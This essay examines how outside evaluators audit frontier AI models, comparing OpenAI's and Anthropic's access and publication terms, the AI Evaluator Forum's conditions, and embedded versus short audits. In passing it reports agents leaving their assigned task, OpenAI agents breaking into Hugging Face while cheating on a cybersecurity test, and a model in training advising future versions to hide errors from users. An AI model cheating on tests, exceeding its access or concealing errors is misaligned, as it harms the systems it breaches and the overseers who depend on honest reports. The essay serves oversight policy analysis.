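Recent arrangements differ in who pays and what the developer controls. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepts no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tasks, but says OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its account before publication. The consultancy Accenture is due to get access comparable to an employee's at Anthropic. But Anthropic pays for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture,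 according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. It offers to pay all of them, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but an auditor that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

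The publication terms are stricter. In one excerpt, assessors may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing. The definition of confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement.

Another excerpt is less restrictive: researchers can publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model, and most information stops being confidential after two years.

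Even under the looser terms, the auditors in a case like RC-2's could publish results for RC-3 once the developer released it unchanged, but they would need approval to publish results for RC-2, which was never released. If the developer refused, readers would learn that the agent stayed within its task in all 30 runs on RC-3, but not that it had left its task in 3 of 300 runs on RC-2. The clean result would then look much more reassuring than it is.

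OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check is harder to limit than the confidentiality check. RC-3's developer, for example, rates F1 as Medium and might sincerely regard the auditors' rating of High as an error. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published work that OpenAI reviewed, so the need for approval evidently doesn't always prevent publication. But readers can't tell how many reports OpenAI changed or stopped.

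### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that publication would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of outside evaluator that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026.

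Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. The third tier adds employee-like access, and so far METR is the only organisation in it.

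Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. Leaks are a plausible concern, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though the key was only for public models.

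Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, without revealing what was cut. METR had already assessed Anthropic's redactions to two reports. It judged the redactions to an earlier sabotage report justified on balance (METR, 2025), and for the report on Claude Opus 4.6 it read the unredacted text and assessed the cuts against four criteria (METR, 2026). Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than trusting the company that made the cuts.

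Some of Anthropic's arrangements do not meet its own standard. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators of frontier models to have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio does not have that freedom to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider giving it broader rights after the current review. Accenture's fee and its joint business with Anthropic are hard to reconcile with financial independence. The non-profits in talks with Anthropic would use their own funding, which avoids this problem but limits the work to what donors will support.

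### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers employee-like access, but the November agreements give them less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and that it will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected internal evaluations and records of earlier runs.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, even if it finds a serious fault in one. It can report such a fault to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings. Transluce plans to disclose which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

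Apollo Research has different terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can suggest which employees it speaks to, but OpenAI must authorise them.

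Apollo also needs confirmation for what those employees tell it. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only after establishing it independently or getting OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal, according to the terms that thezvi quotes. Casual remarks are often wrong, so there is a sensible reason for the rule, but it also gives OpenAI a say in which of its employees' statements count as evidence.

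The rule is more worrying when combined with the limits on who can talk to the assessors. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This might deter employees from reporting problems. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

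Goodfire's assignment is the least like an audit. Its researchers will study the inside of OpenAI's models during training, and ITPro reports that the main audience is OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will publish some findings. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. The work could make the models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence.

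| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stricter excerpt, 2025 | Unreleased models and other confidential material, as needed | Only what OpenAI approves in writing |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can criticise |
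| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exceptions | The same as in the second tier |
| OpenAI pilot (Transluce) | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and records | Findings on released models only, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI pilot (Apollo Research) | Evidence on agreed claims, models and periods; authorised staff | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

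### The evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, before either company had announced these terms, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum is an association of organisations that test AI. Its letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators control their own text and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
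2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact material only for narrow reasons and within a time limit.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect the data of customers and other third parties.

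METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it falls short of the fifth because Anthropic withholds its models' architecture. Accenture's other business with Anthropic conflicts with the first condition. OpenAI's pilot does better on the second, since it involves four organisations, and Transluce can take its concerns to the board committee. But the pilot clearly fails the fifth.

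The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce will use it in its final report on OpenAI to describe the terms it worked under. The standard gives readers a common way to learn how free the evaluators were, regardless of what they found.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. By his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also reads AEF-1 as allowing a competitor to control an evaluator that discloses the ownership, and the evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives a hypothetical example of an evaluator who used to work for the company he is assessing and gave his shares in it to his sister. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at the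 company at four times his salary.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator could promise not to take a job with the company for a year after the report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it.

Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. A company can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, and it doesn't have to give a reason. A fund that paid evaluators regardless of their findings would protect their income, but they would still need the company's permission to test its models. This will probably remain a problem as long as companies choose their own evaluators.

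The Forum also has an interest in the conditions it writes. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, so some of the people who write the conditions will have to meet them. Evaluators know best what their work requires, but they might prefer conditions that their own organisations already satisfy.

An auditor can at least disclose who else could influence the report's text. For RC-3, this would take only one more row: "Developer's rights over this report: it could ask us to remove confidential details, but not conclusions. It asked for two cuts. We made both, though we think one was unnecessary."

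### Embedded evaluators or a short audit?

Apollo Research argues that outside testers should work inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, had begun leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. An auditor who got only the finished model might never see those instructions.

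Apollo Research wants outsiders to carry out what it calls training-run assessments, which would examine intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at its training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo expects these assessments to detect scheming better than tests of the final checkpoint, but it also intends to sell or otherwise provide them.

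Apollo's pilot at OpenAI puts part of this into practice. Apollo and OpenAI first agree on a claim, such as that training did not reward subversion, and on the models and period it covers. Apollo then gets the relevant evidence, which here includes training code, data, rewards and the model's written reasoning. It can also question intermediate checkpoints directly. It publishes its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. Apollo plans two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on the other three claims.

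This design is easier to check than a general verdict on safety, because readers can compare each claim with the evidence for it. However, auditors may not examine faults outside the agreed claims. METR's assignment at OpenAI partly avoids this problem. OpenAI selected the training run, but within the agreed access METR can decide what to investigate first and change its approach as it learns more.

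Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results useful now that companies have promised outsiders access. Working inside an AI company does not prove that an evaluator's assessment was thorough, partly because evaluators can have far more records than they can read. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues describe evaluators struggling with the volume of records that agents generate, and note that the tools for analysing those records also need evaluation.

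The researchers who carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to go through the material. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) More access would not have helped the researchers much without more time or better tools.

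A short audit has the advantage of testing a fixed version of a model and producing a dated report. If RC-3's auditors are wrong about F1, someone can repeat their attempts on the version listed in the manifest. An embedded evaluator studies a company whose models, monitors and staff keep changing, so a conclusion such as "the monitoring is adequate" may be hard for someone else to check later.

Records also matter when auditors make a mistake. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* discusses what a customer can do if an evaluator discovers, three months later, that its harness was misconfigured. A fault in one of Irregular's test scenarios let a model reach a real website while operating as if it were still inside the exercise. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. A developer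 can find the affected runs only if somebody recorded the version and configuration for each one. SC Media's columnist wants contracts to require such records.

Embedded evaluators could keep the same records by tying each conclusion to particular checkpoints, logs and dates. This takes deliberate effort, whereas auditors of a single release candidate have a specific version to record from the start.

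Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. For example, bank examiners have legal powers, while METR has access by agreement. A long-standing worry about bank examiners also applies here: people who share an office with those they assess may become reluctant to criticise them. A ten-day audit reduces that risk, but it also gives auditors less time to find problems.

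The two arrangements work best together. RC-3's auditors assumed that the developer had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and that the service they tested was really running RC-3. They could not check either assumption from outside. An embedded evaluator could look at the training records and the servers and perhaps replace both assumptions with evidence, which would let the auditors spend their time attacking the version that customers will use. The Forum also describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside scrutiny, including public transparency and access for other researchers.

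### The EU code and the White House Accord

Most of the terms above come from private agreements that the companies can change. The EU's code of practice carries more weight because it is linked to the AI Act. It calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice. Its third draft required developers to send reports to a regulator, but that requirement does not cover what an auditor must publish or who can edit it.

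Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which NPR took as a signal that there would be no government regulation for now. The companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. OpenAI says its November pilot supports that commitment.

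The Accord does not seem to have given evaluators common rules. In November, OpenAI told NPR that there were still no standards for embedded evaluations. Each company can therefore negotiate different terms with each evaluator.

Governments can also get information through investigations and lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs, and California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Investigators and courts can demand documents that an evaluator can only request. But they usually act after something has gone wrong, while an audit is supposed to find problems before the model is released.

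People could also disagree about what "independent" means in the Accord. An auditor could choose its own tests, earn the same fee whatever it found, and still need the developer's written approval to publish. A company might call that auditor independent, but the signatories of the Forum's letter would not.
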